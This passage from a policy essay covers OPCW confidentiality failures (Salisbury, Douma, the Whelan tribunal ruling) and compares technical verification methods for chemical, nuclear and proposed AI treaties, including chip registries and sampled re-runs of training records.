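How Lavrov got the document is unclear. The attempted hack is an unlikely source, since the Dutch had stopped it only the day before. If somebody at the OPCW or the laboratory gave it to Russia, that person breached confidentiality. If Russia received it officially, Lavrov breached confidentiality by reading it out. If Russian spies stole it, the confidentiality rules hardly apply, and Russia would be treated more leniently under them than if it had been given the document, because a member state must keep secret only what it receives in confidence from the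 OPCW.

Whichever route the protected document took, confidentiality failed, because a government used it to defend itself against an accusation. Lavrov could argue that he was exposing evidence the OPCW had concealed, and for a few days nobody outside the organisation could easily prove him wrong. To answer him, the OPCW had to reveal part of its quality checks. Anyone who leaks one page of a secret file has this advantage, because the file's owner can correct a false impression only by disclosing more.

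### The Douma documents

The Fact-Finding Mission went to Syria five times in 2018 to investigate the deaths in Douma. In its final report of 1 March 2019, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian government targets within a week of the deaths, so a finding that there was no attack would have embarrassed three of the OPCW's most powerful members.

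In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group that disputed Western accounts of the war, published a 15-page paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson argued that two gas cylinders at the scene were more likely to have been "manually placed" than dropped from the air, which implied that rebels had put them there. Two days later the OPCW suspended him and had him escorted out of the building. In October Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of the mission's first draft and left the OPCW in August 2018, addressed an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". The panel included José Bustani, whom the OPCW's members had removed as Director-General in 2002. WikiLeaks then published ten documents over several weeks.

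Arias opened an inquiry in July 2019. His deputy, Odette Melono, led it with help from two outside investigators, according to her briefing to members (OPCW (2020)). They interviewed 29 people and went through emails. Their findings appeared in the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B".

According to the investigators, Henderson contacted companies in July 2018 about an engineering study of the cylinders, and the head of the mission told him to stop approaching outsiders. The next month he recruited professors at a university anyway and told them, falsely, that the OPCW was engaging them. In September he got written permission from a senior official who did not know about the earlier instruction. He met the professors twice while on leave, wrote to them from his personal Gmail account,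 and gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material. The investigators examined the drive and found documents and images classed as Highly Protected, the most secret of the OPCW's three classes. He also showed his paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

Henderson denied being the leaker and said he had given the professors only open-source information, according to *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), an article on the American site Antiwar.com. The drive is better evidence than his denial, unless the investigators misread the labels on its contents. He never had to explain the drive because he refused to take part in the inquiry.

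The investigators found less against Whelan. They concluded that after leaving the OPCW he had kept discussing Highly Protected information with its employees, some of whom did not need to know it. The published findings do not mention the Brussels panel, which was a much more obvious disclosure to outsiders. Al-Bab called it an apparently "flagrant breach".

The inquiry was prompted by the leak of Henderson's paper but did not establish who was responsible. The investigators found insufficient evidence that either man had given the paper to the website. Yet Reuters' *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds* reported that two former employees had leaked confidential information, a breach that "fueled a Russian-backed theory" about Douma. Many readers must have concluded that the OPCW had found the source of the leaked paper.

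Russia may have seen the paper before the public did. On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before the paper appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter making points about the cylinders that were "remarkably similar" to Henderson's, according to Al-Bab. Russian engineers could also have reached the same conclusions from photographs. No public evidence shows that Russia directed or paid either inspector. Both had an ordinary reason for acting as they did, since they thought their colleagues had got the science wrong.

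### A disagreement marked "Highly Protected"

The inspectors answered the charge of leaking by saying that the OPCW had used confidentiality to hide a scientific dispute. Whelan's main example was a June 2018 meeting with German military toxicologists. According to *‘Highly Protected’* (Maté, 2026), an article by a journalist who has championed the inspectors for years, the toxicologists told the OPCW that the victims had apparently collapsed at once and foamed heavily at the mouth and nose, and that this did not fit chlorine poisoning. Whelan's draft included their opinion, but the final report left out both the opinion and any record of the meeting.

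Whelan (2026) says he wrote to Arias about the omission in March and April 2019 and asked for a meeting. Arias replied in June, reminding him of his secrecy agreement but not addressing the issue of the toxicologists. In August Whelan emailed two OPCW colleagues who had been in Germany with him and asked them to help raise the matter. They forwarded the email to Arias's chief of cabinet, who answered that "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". Whelan learned the same day that he was a suspect in the leak.

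Whelan told this story himself, but he took the chief of cabinet's reply from papers the OPCW submitted in its own defence, so the quotation is probably accurate. The email also looks less like a leak than the inquiry made it sound, because it described the toxicologists' views to people who had heard them in person.

The OPCW also complained that Whelan's letters to Arias, its Director-General, contained Highly Protected information. Arias almost certainly had a need to know it. Sending a letter through an insecure channel could still have been a breach, because the OPCW's policy covers mishandling that creates a clear risk of disclosure. But if employees commit an offence by telling the Director-General what may be wrong with a report, they have a reason to tell a journalist instead.

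The "need to know" rule could also exclude a critic. When governments asked questions about the mission's interim report in July 2018, the head of the mission refused to show the questions to Whelan, the report's main author. At Whelan's later appeal, the OPCW told the tribunal that he had come to the office every day demanding access, and that he had already handed over his Douma files. Whelan says he asked once, and quotes a letter in which Arias told him he had remained part of the team until the handover was complete on 3 August.

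Arias told members that the two inspectors were not whistleblowers, but "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", and that they had incomplete information. The second point was strong, because the mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, nearly all of them after Whelan had left, and consulted three independent experts on the cylinders in late 2018. The inquiry found that Whelan had raised some concerns about the draft interim report but then confirmed in writing that he agreed with the report. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) argued that the leaked papers disproved the claim that managers had doctored the draft, though they did confirm a dispute with one employee. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019) reported that Arias had said in May 2019 that the Secretariat encouraged "serious and professional debates".

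None of this explains why the toxicologists' opinion was missing. In its case against Whelan, the OPCW acknowledged that the final report had left out the toxicologists' information, which it classed as Highly Protected. That confirms the omission and the label but not the motive, although Maté treats it as a confession of censorship. The OPCW had a respectable reason to protect the toxicologists' identities, and even mentioning Germany would have narrowed the possibilities to a small group of military specialists. But it could have written that some of the experts it consulted thought the symptoms did not fit chlorine, and then explained why it disagreed. In 2023 another OPCW team did report the view of a different, unnamed toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine.

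The inspectors were therefore right that secrecy hid a disagreement from the public, though not necessarily right about Douma. The secrecy also hurt the OPCW, because until the draft leaked, Whelan's supporters could claim almost anything about it. "Alex" reportedly said that it described Douma as "a non chemical-related event". According to Al-Bab, the draft listed a non-chemical event only as one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack.

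### Brendan Whelan's appeal

Arias censured Whelan in 2020 and barred him for life from working for the OPCW, two of the mild penalties it can impose on former employees. Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which had ruled for Bustani in 2003.

The tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process. According to Almassian in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, an interview programme sympathetic to Whelan, it set aside the disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. He had sought €350,000. Al-Bab, which is hostile to Whelan, reports the same damages and grounds, and both accounts agree that the judges did not decide what happened in Douma. The ruling went almost unnoticed for about six months, until Maté published an article by Whelan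 on 30 April 2026.

The ruling overturned Whelan's punishment and established that the OPCW had failed to judge him fairly, but it did not establish that he had kept the organisation's secrets. Whelan wrote that the ruling vindicated him and his supporters. The inquiry had found insufficient evidence that he contributed to the leak of Henderson's paper and had faulted him for other disclosures, but he described the censure as punishment for his supposed part in that leak. According to Al-Bab, the tribunal had apparently also called for the OPCW to withdraw the inquiry's report, but the report was still on the organisation's website in May 2026.

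The OPCW had punished somebody over confidentiality and lost on procedure at least once before, in the case of the employee whom Bustani dismissed in 1997. Part of the problem is the Director-General's double role. Whelan had accused Arias's organisation of misconduct and complained to Arias about it. Arias then ordered the inquiry, had his own deputy run it and decided the penalty. An outside body could have investigated the same facts with more authority, and its findings might have survived the appeal. An employee thinking of leaking now knows that the worst likely punishment is a letter of censure, which a tribunal may cancel.

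### Sharing by majority vote

The Syrian files could leave the OPCW through authorised sharing as well as through hacking and leaks. On 27 June 2018, its members adopted a decision called "Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use", over the opposition of Syria and its allies. The decision required the Secretariat to preserve information and provide it to the UN's investigators, chiefly the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which the UN General Assembly had created in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. It also led to a new Investigation and Identification Team, which names the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

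Passing classified information to the UN is a "release", so without Syria's consent it had to serve the needs of the treaty. The members had now approved a whole category of sharing in advance. The disclosure was permitted, and it shows how a majority can interpret the treaty's needs against the wishes of an unpopular government.

There is a good argument for this interpretation. A treaty that bans chemical weapons needs some way to deal with people who use them, and an accused government should not be able to keep the evidence of its own crimes secret. The risk is that more people see evidence when it is used in a trial than when it is used for a report. A court normally has to show it to the defendants and their lawyers, who may be able to identify an anonymous witness. Other governments may also tell inspectors less if they expect prosecutors to read the notes.

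The public objections were mainly to naming culprits, not to sharing files. Some members maintained that the treaty gave the OPCW no power to name culprits. In 2019 Russia and its allies threatened to block the OPCW's budget if it included money for the new team, Arab News reported. At the members' conference in 2021, Russia led an attempt to delete the paragraphs on the team from the OPCW's annual report, and Laos also objected to the team, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the meeting on a disarmament website. If the treaty did not allow the OPCW to name culprits, the sharing would be hard to defend too, because helping to identify them could not be one of the treaty's needs. But Russia was also protecting an ally, and its own use of the Salisbury report suggests that it did not oppose disclosure in principle.

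The team's reports go to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The fifth, published in January 2026, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Syria's new government, which took over after Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, helped the investigators with access and original documents. The OPCW has also published three reports on its visits to Ukraine because Ukraine asked it to. They confirm that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot control agent that the treaty bans in warfare.

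### Who may read Syria's papers

On 15 January 2026 the new Syrian authorities handed the OPCW's team in Damascus 34 sealed boxes of documents. The boxes held more than 50,000 pages, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW had already collected about 6,000 documents from sites it visited in 2025. Papers like these could show who ordered chemicals, who designed munitions and which foreign firms supplied the equipment. Prosecutors would want to identify the people involved, and some governments might want to keep the firms' names secret.

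Arias told the Executive Council in March that OPCW experts had scanned the papers and were analysing them. He did not announce any special rules on who else could read them, so access depends on the general rules and two decisions about Syria. Within the Secretariat, the usual "need to know" rule applies. Syria supplied the papers, so it can ask for them to be classified and presumably knows what is in them.

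Other members have a stronger claim to information about Syria than about most countries. When Syria joined the treaty in 2013, the Executive Council required the Secretariat to make the information covered by its decision on destroying Syria's chemical weapons available to all members. Arias applied this rule strictly in early 2026. Inspectors had gone to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials said somebody had removed the cylinders a month earlier and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The OPCW sent Syria a diplomatic note about this on 28 January and circulated it to every member a week later, saying it was obliged to.

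If the duty covers a note that embarrassed Syria's new government, it probably also covers the main facts that the OPCW learns from the boxes. Members' right to demand the pages themselves is less certain. The treaty normally gives members declarations and the general results of verification, and a government would struggle to show that it needed a particular scientist's personnel file to judge compliance. The UN's investigators could ask for relevant papers under the decision of June 2018, but the public has no right to see them.

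The current Syrian government has less reason than most to resist, because the papers incriminate its predecessor. That could change if the papers name people who now work for it, or sites that its army wants to keep. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, will have to settle any doubtful cases. She had taken office by October 2026, when she visited Syria, according to press releases listed in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

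### How often confidentiality fails

Besides these incidents, which were unusual enough to make the news, the OPCW records ordinary failures. According to its annual report, its security office investigated 26 incidents in 2023 that turned out to be breaches (OPCW (2024)). Of these, 25 were mistakes by member states in handling confidential information, none with a high impact. The report's account of security does not describe the remaining breach. In 2024, after the office had trained officials at regional meetings, the number of mistakes by states fell to 10, as the OPCW reported the following year.

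| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling errors by member states | 25 | 10 |
| Errors per 100 members | 13 | 5 |

The rates assume 193 members in both years. The chance that a given document goes astray would be a more useful figure, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many documents changed hands. Most of the errors were probably like sending a letter to the wrong office, so they are not comparable with the leaks in the earlier calculation about Marsh & Sons, which assumed about one leak a year in total. But if one error in 20 let information reach somebody who should not have had it, there would have been 1.25 leaks in 2023 and 0.5 in 2024, so that assumption was not wildly pessimistic.

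Formal disputes are rarer still. The Confidentiality Commission, which can mediate between a member and the OPCW, received no disputes to mediate from its creation in 1997 to May 2016, according to a press release (OPCW (2016)). Its 2018 meeting included a simulated exercise, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) announced another mock dispute to rehearse conciliation and arbitration.

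Nineteen years without a dispute is encouraging, but it leaves room for a fairly high underlying rate. If disputes arose at random at an average of r a year, the chance of seeing none in 19 years would be

e^(−19r).

With r = 0.16, or about one dispute every six years, this comes to roughly 5%. The record therefore makes it unlikely that serious disputes arose more often than that, assuming governments took their grievances to the Commission. They may not have, because its recommendations are not binding and a complaint would draw attention to whatever had leaked.

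The greater weakness of all these figures is that they include only the breaches somebody noticed. The expected number of recorded breaches is the true number multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. That chance may be high for a misaddressed document, since the recipient can report it, but it is very low for theft by a competent spy. If spies stole one file a year and the OPCW discovered one theft in 50, it would record, on average, one theft every 50 years. The fall from 25 errors to 10 is reasonable evidence that training made officials more careful, but it provides no evidence about theft.

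The OPCW detected more than 3,600 hacking attempts on its accounts in 2023, about ten a day, and more than 4,500 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords. It reported that the attacks were becoming more sophisticated and more targeted at particular employees, and the trend continued in 2024. It did not say who was behind them, and some may have come from criminals, who send many phishing emails indiscriminately to make money.

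The OPCW has continued to honour some requests for confidentiality. Eight states have declared stocks of chemical weapons, and one of them asked the organisation to treat its name as Highly Protected. More than 25 years after the treaty took effect, OPCW reports still call that country only "a State Party", although outside experts have long identified it as South Korea.

The OPCW has spent heavily on its building since intruders got in on 3 December 2021. It has installed new turnstiles, doors and floor-to-ceiling glass in the lobby. In its report on 2024, it estimated that the remaining work would cost €6 million, half of it for a new perimeter fence and intrusion detection. It still had to find €2 million of the funding for the fence. The fence would not have stopped the Russians in the car park, because wifi signals can pass through it.

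## Replacing promises with technical limits, and the proposals for AI, 1990s to 2026

Fences and staff training protect files an inspectorate already holds. Since the 1990s, governments have also tried designs that depend less on a secretariat's discretion. An inspectorate can collect less, so there is little to leak, or give every member the same data, so no member gains by getting it first. Advocates of AI treaties have borrowed from both approaches.

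### Chemical instruments that report less

OPCW inspectors who take a sample at a plant usually put it through a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the mixture down a long tube, and different chemicals come out at different times. The spectrometer breaks each one into fragments and records their masses, and an analyst can look up the resulting pattern in a library of known chemicals.

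The instrument produces data on everything in the sample, including the plant's trade secrets. In the early 1990s an analyst had to search the data in detail to find a nerve agent, and could work out the rest of the mixture along the way. NIST, the American government's measurement institute, says this was a critical issue for the United States and many other countries when they were considering the treaty.

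In 1995 Steve Stein of NIST began developing a program, now called AMDIS, that compares each component of a sample with a library of chemical weapons agents and their ingredients and reports only the matches. It can also use the time a chemical took to pass through the instrument's tube, which reduces false alarms. The OPCW accepted the program for inspections after the treaty took effect. An inspector working in this "restricted" mode learns whether a listed chemical is present, but not which catalyst the plant uses.

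These limits can cause inspectors to miss things. The OPCW laboratory acknowledges that restricted mode may keep its chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample, and that its database may lack the chemical a plant is making. The database covers about 5,000 compounds, while a single entry in Schedule 2 covers an infinite number, as Blum and Mamidanna (2014), two of the laboratory's chemists, noted in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Every member state can consult the database, so a government that wanted to cheat could pick an agent missing from it. The OPCW's *Verification* (2015), a report by a group of scientific advisers, added that the database lacked some incapacitating chemicals and riot control agents. The OPCW therefore looks beyond the database when it investigates an alleged attack.

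The restriction is also only a software setting. The spectrometer still measures everything, and inspectors carry NIST's general library in case they need it. They divide each sample into eight portions and set five aside for outside laboratories, whose analysts could see far more. A factory owner still has to trust the inspectors to use the right mode, but their choice of mode is easier to monitor than what a chemist remembers afterwards.

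### A yes or no for warheads

The problem is harder in nuclear disarmament. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a warhead can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how much plutonium is inside, and perhaps how the bomb works. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment with an "information barrier". The detector sits in a sealed box with a simple computer, which checks a few properties, such as whether the plutonium exceeds an agreed mass. The box then shows a green or red light without showing the inspector the measurements.

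A green light means only that the object passed the chosen tests. A lump of plutonium of the right mass and quality could pass too, so a state might present such lumps for dismantling and keep its warheads. Inspectors can instead compare each object with a reference warhead, but they need to know that the reference is real. They might choose it at random from missiles on duty.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to make the comparison without recording the secret. Suppose 300 neutrons pass through a genuine warhead at one point and reach a detector. The host has secretly preloaded the detector with a count of 700, so the total is 1,000. At every other point, the host preloads whatever count will bring the total for a genuine warhead to 1,000. A genuine warhead then gives a uniform reading, from which inspectors learn nothing about its insides.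 A fake that lets through 450 neutrons at the first point gives a reading of 1,150 there.

The host could cheat by loading a special set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. A cheating host has at best an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and at best a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, over five rounds.

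Inspectors have not yet used a measurement like this to confirm a warhead under any treaty. American and Russian inspectors have used neutron detectors for the easier job of confirming that an object is *not* nuclear, where a low count reveals very little.

### The same data for everybody

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, addresses mistrust by sharing its monitoring data. Its network has 337 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from a 2026 research workshop on arms control and AI. Most are stations that look for the tremors, sound waves or radioactive particles from a nuclear explosion. They send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which makes the raw data and its own list of events available to every signatory. Each government decides for itself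 whether an event was a bomb or an earthquake, and the centre makes no accusations.

Equal access would have prevented the Security Council's quarrel in December 2002 over who could read Iraq's full declaration. But it works for the test ban mainly because the data are fairly harmless. A seismometer hundreds of kilometres away reveals almost nothing about a weapon's design. Sharing Iraq's full declaration with everyone would also have shared its instructions for making weapons.

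Distance also limits what the network can detect. Its designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, but a government might hide a much smaller test, especially in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. That government would have the same data as everyone else and could study what the network misses. The treaty has never taken effect, so nobody can demand the on-site inspection that might settle a doubtful case.

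A host can also stop sending data. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting. Russian officials said sharing the data was voluntary. Equal access let everyone see that data was missing, but gave them no way to replace it.

### What AI inspectors would see

Developers train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips over several months. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A thief would need only computers to use it, whereas using a stolen chemical process still requires a factory. An inspectorate that held copies of the weights would be a far more tempting target than the OPCW.

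The least intrusive proposals cover only the number and location of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, a chip could answer signals from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), adds a worldwide registry of chips and identity checks on buyers. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes that data centres file confidential inventories of all their hardware, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA.

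Chip counts show how much computing a country could do, but inspectors need records of computation to find out what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, "taps" that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with employees, and national intelligence agencies.

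*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes furthest. It was published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetical operations. A state would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency and hand over all the training code. The agency's staff would get supervised access to the data and could demand copies of the model, including the finished version. States would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and update the register at least every 90 days.

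Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check a model's code and weights without seeing them, just as the information barrier lets inspectors check a warhead. They would use "confidential computing", in which a chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. The developer can read the program beforehand and insist that it output no more than "pass" or "fail".

Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon any of this could work. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates both replayable training records and tamper-proof monitoring processors as still needing research and development.

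Scher and Thiergart are hopeful for a different reason. They argue that inspectors can often use more physical access to make up for technology that is not ready. That may well save an agreement, but it also means relying again on inspectors' promises of confidentiality, which the technology was supposed to replace.

### Confidentiality, staff and intelligence

The proposals differ as much over who should be in charge as over the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same thresholds as the draft treaty but puts the United States and China in charge. It lists leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks.

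| Proposal | Protection of secrets | Staff | National intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Agency keeps declared runs secret unless it finds a violation | Each state sends a representative to the research division | States must use it to check compliance |
| Scher and colleagues | Accepts some risk of leaks | Inspectors with continuing access to chips | Agencies help find chips; the US and China also verify independently |
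| Baker and colleagues | Pass-or-fail results, jointly vetted devices | Regular contact between inspectors and companies' employees | One of six sources of evidence |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Relies mainly on remote monitoring, but favours sharing information among members | A permanent inspectorate modelled on the OPCW | Treaty should not obstruct it |

The draft treaty's staffing rule is weaker than UNMOVIC's, which barred employees from taking instructions from governments. The research division, part of the agency's secretariat, would include national representatives. It would review sensitive AI research from every member and decide what to ban. The representatives would have an obvious reason to report to their own governments, and the articles on research do not forbid this. The draft is more careful about challenge inspections. Both the inspected state and the state requesting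 the inspection would have to approve the inspectors, who could pass on only information relevant to the treaty.

The agency's Director-General would also be vulnerable, because the Executive Council could recall them by a two-thirds majority. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so a recall would take ten votes if everyone voted. The article on the agency's structure doesn't require misconduct for a recall, and members of the OPCW used the same gap in its rules against José Bustani.

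Differences in pay could also put companies' secrets at risk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years. An AI inspector who had seen five companies' methods and had to leave after seven years would be an attractive hire for a sixth company, even after signing a secrecy agreement.

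### Checking a training record without taking it away

The most promising way to avoid such problems is to let inspectors test a developer's records where they are stored. Suppose Larch, an invented company, says it trained a model with permitted data and a permitted amount of computing. Larch saved the model's weights at regular intervals, dividing the training run into 10,000 segments. The check has four steps.

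1. Larch puts each segment's data, code, starting weights and final weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file changes the fingerprint completely. Larch combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left, and publishes that.
2. After publication, a random draw picks 60 segments. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, takes its random numbers from a source that does not exist until after the commitment, so nobody can prepare for the draw.
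3. Inspectors confirm that each chosen segment matches the published fingerprint. They load its starting weights, repeat the training, and compare the result with the final weights that Larch recorded.
4. The inspectors report whether the segments passed. The weights, code and data stay in the building.

If 5% of the segments are false, the chance that a randomly chosen one is honest is 0.95. The chance of finding at least one false segment among 60 is therefore

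1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%. The inspectors have repeated only 0.6% of the computing. The number of checks they need depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, which makes the method attractive for very large models.

Checking a sample of segments works much less well against a small deception. If 1% of the segments are false, 60 checks have only a 45% chance of catching one, and inspectors need 299 checks for a 95% chance. If only one segment out of 10,000 is false, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it. A developer who lied about the size of a run would probably have to falsify many segments, but one who slipped in a little forbidden data might need to falsify only a few.

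Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close this gap by recording a compact summary of the weights at every step. A cheater then has to either change many weights at once, which replaying is more likely to expose, or leave a trace in the summary. They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and it made training take up to 19% longer. The largest current models have hundreds of billions or more. Liu and Sharma also designed the system to make research reproducible, not to withstand a government.

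The 95% figure also holds only if a re-run always exposes a false segment. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to forge results that pass the test without ever computing them. If the test caught only half of the false segments it examined, the chance of detection would fall to 78%.

Honest developers can also fail. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so repeating a segment rarely gives exactly the same result, and the inspectors have to allow some difference. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme for checking contractors who train models for others, sets the allowance by experiment and pays the contractor only if every sampled stretch passes. If an honest segment had a 0.1% chance of failing, Larch would have about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 checks. After a false alarm, it would have to choose between remaining under suspicion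 and showing the inspectors more. The OPCW faced a similar choice over the Salisbury samples, when it had to explain its secret quality control to answer Lavrov.

A "pass" reveals very little when the segments are chosen at random. Sixty verdicts contain at most 60 bits of information, whereas a model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion. But inspectors who could choose their own questions would learn more than this comparison suggests. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million, which might be a customer's name or an important setting in the training code. The developer therefore needs a say in which checks the program can run and how much it can output.

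The check also cannot detect computing that Larch did not declare. The company could record one run accurately and conduct another in a different building. Baker and colleagues therefore combine re-running with power sensors, to see whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity, and with tracking to find hidden chips.

This scheme works only if Larch cannot make two records with the same fingerprint. Otherwise it could publish the fingerprint and show inspectors whichever record was clean. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, said that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. One of those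 standards builds digital signatures entirely out of hash functions, so the common hash functions are probably still sound. A treaty meant to last for decades would still need a way to replace them.

### Who builds and certifies the equipment

Larch's inspectors need computers for the re-run, but Larch can rig the result if it supplies them, and the machines may carry secrets out if the inspectors bring them in. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors provide and guard the computers, while the developer controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people on the way out. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified. The draft treaty instead allows re-runs at the agency's own facility, which would require the developer to send its code, data and weights there.

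The chemical inspectors have faced a milder form of this problem since the 1990s. An American agency wrote the software that protects other countries' factories, and the Pentagon paid for it. The OPCW's own laboratory maintains and certifies the instruments. Anyone can download the program free from NIST's *AMDIS* page and try it on known samples. This is a real safeguard, but testing the public copy does little to verify the laptop that an inspector brings.

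Gary Mallard of NIST chaired the group that checked the OPCW's chemical data and also advised the American delegation on handling samples. After leaving NIST in 2006, he ran the OPCW laboratory for three and a half years, and later became a NIST contractor. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly or that the software did anything it shouldn't have, and few people had his expertise. But a government that distrusted Washington would have had to trust American work at several points.

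The UN avoided such doubts in Syria in 2013 by not sending samples to any of the seven OPCW-approved laboratories in the five permanent members of the Security Council. It could do this because there were about a dozen approved laboratories in other countries. The choice of advanced chips is narrower, because few countries can design or manufacture them and the leading AI chips come from American companies.

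The chips' existing security features are also weak. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology of this kind. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion. They therefore see advantages in separate monitoring devices with simple, public designs that both sides have examined. One such design puts a processor in a case that destroys its secrets if anybody opens it. This reassures the inspectors but also stops the host from looking inside for a transmitter, so the two sides would have to take apart a random selection of devices before sealing the rest.

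Random selection protects the inspectors better than it protects the host. A developer that wants to hide a large training run has to falsify many records, so a modest sample will probably catch it, but a spy may need only one compromised device. If somebody had tampered with 10 devices out of a million, taking apart 299 chosen at random would find a compromised one about 0.3% of the time. The host would do better to cut off every device's communications, which Baker and colleagues also recommend, and to treat the dismantling as a supplement.

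### The routes governments have used before

Technical limits work better against demands for files than against the other old routes. If an inspectorate has only a list of passes and failures, Washington or Beijing would learn almost nothing by demanding it. Under the draft treaty, however, the agency would hold training code and perhaps finished models, and its Executive Council would have to provide "appropriate information in its possession" in a dispute. A future Director-General could face the same pressure that Bustani described over inspection reports, but over much more valuable files.

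Keeping so little information has a drawback, since members may want evidence before they act on an accusation. A government that receives only the word "fail" has to trust the machine and whoever certified it, and will ask for more evidence if it wants to convince its own parliament or the Security Council.

Exceptions in the confidentiality rules would then matter again. If the agency in the draft treaty decides that a declared training run breaks the treaty's rules, it must give all members "sufficient information to determine whether a violation occurred". If the violation is the use of an illegal training method, that information might be the method itself, so the finding could spread the technique that the treaty is meant to suppress. The recipes in Iraq's declaration posed the same problem.

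The draft also authorises members to take "protective actions" against anyone building superintelligence, as a last resort. These include military strikes on AI hardware and sabotage by hacking. The register of chip locations would help states choose targets. Using declarations this way would breach the CWC, but under this draft a government could argue that it was enforcing the treaty. Some states might therefore hesitate to file an honest register for fear of their neighbours, even if the agency leaked nothing.

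Intelligence officers on the staff would learn less from a sealed computer than UNSCOM's borrowed experts learned by walking through Iraqi buildings. But most of the proposals still send people to the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet AI companies' employees in person so that whistleblowers can speak up, which would also give intelligence officers an excellent way to meet possible sources. The draft treaty would let the agency track the jobs and whereabouts of people who had worked on banned research. Iran had much weaker grounds when it accused the IAEA of exposing its scientists, and after the murders of scientists there, researchers would want to know who could read such a list.

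Covert collection is the method that technology is least likely to prevent. Baker and colleagues warn that makers could build spying or sabotage functions into the monitoring devices, as American technicians reportedly did with UNSCOM's camera relays. Publishing the devices' designs and cutting off their communications would make this harder than it was in Iraq, but would not stop anyone from planting microphones in hotels or hacking from car parks.

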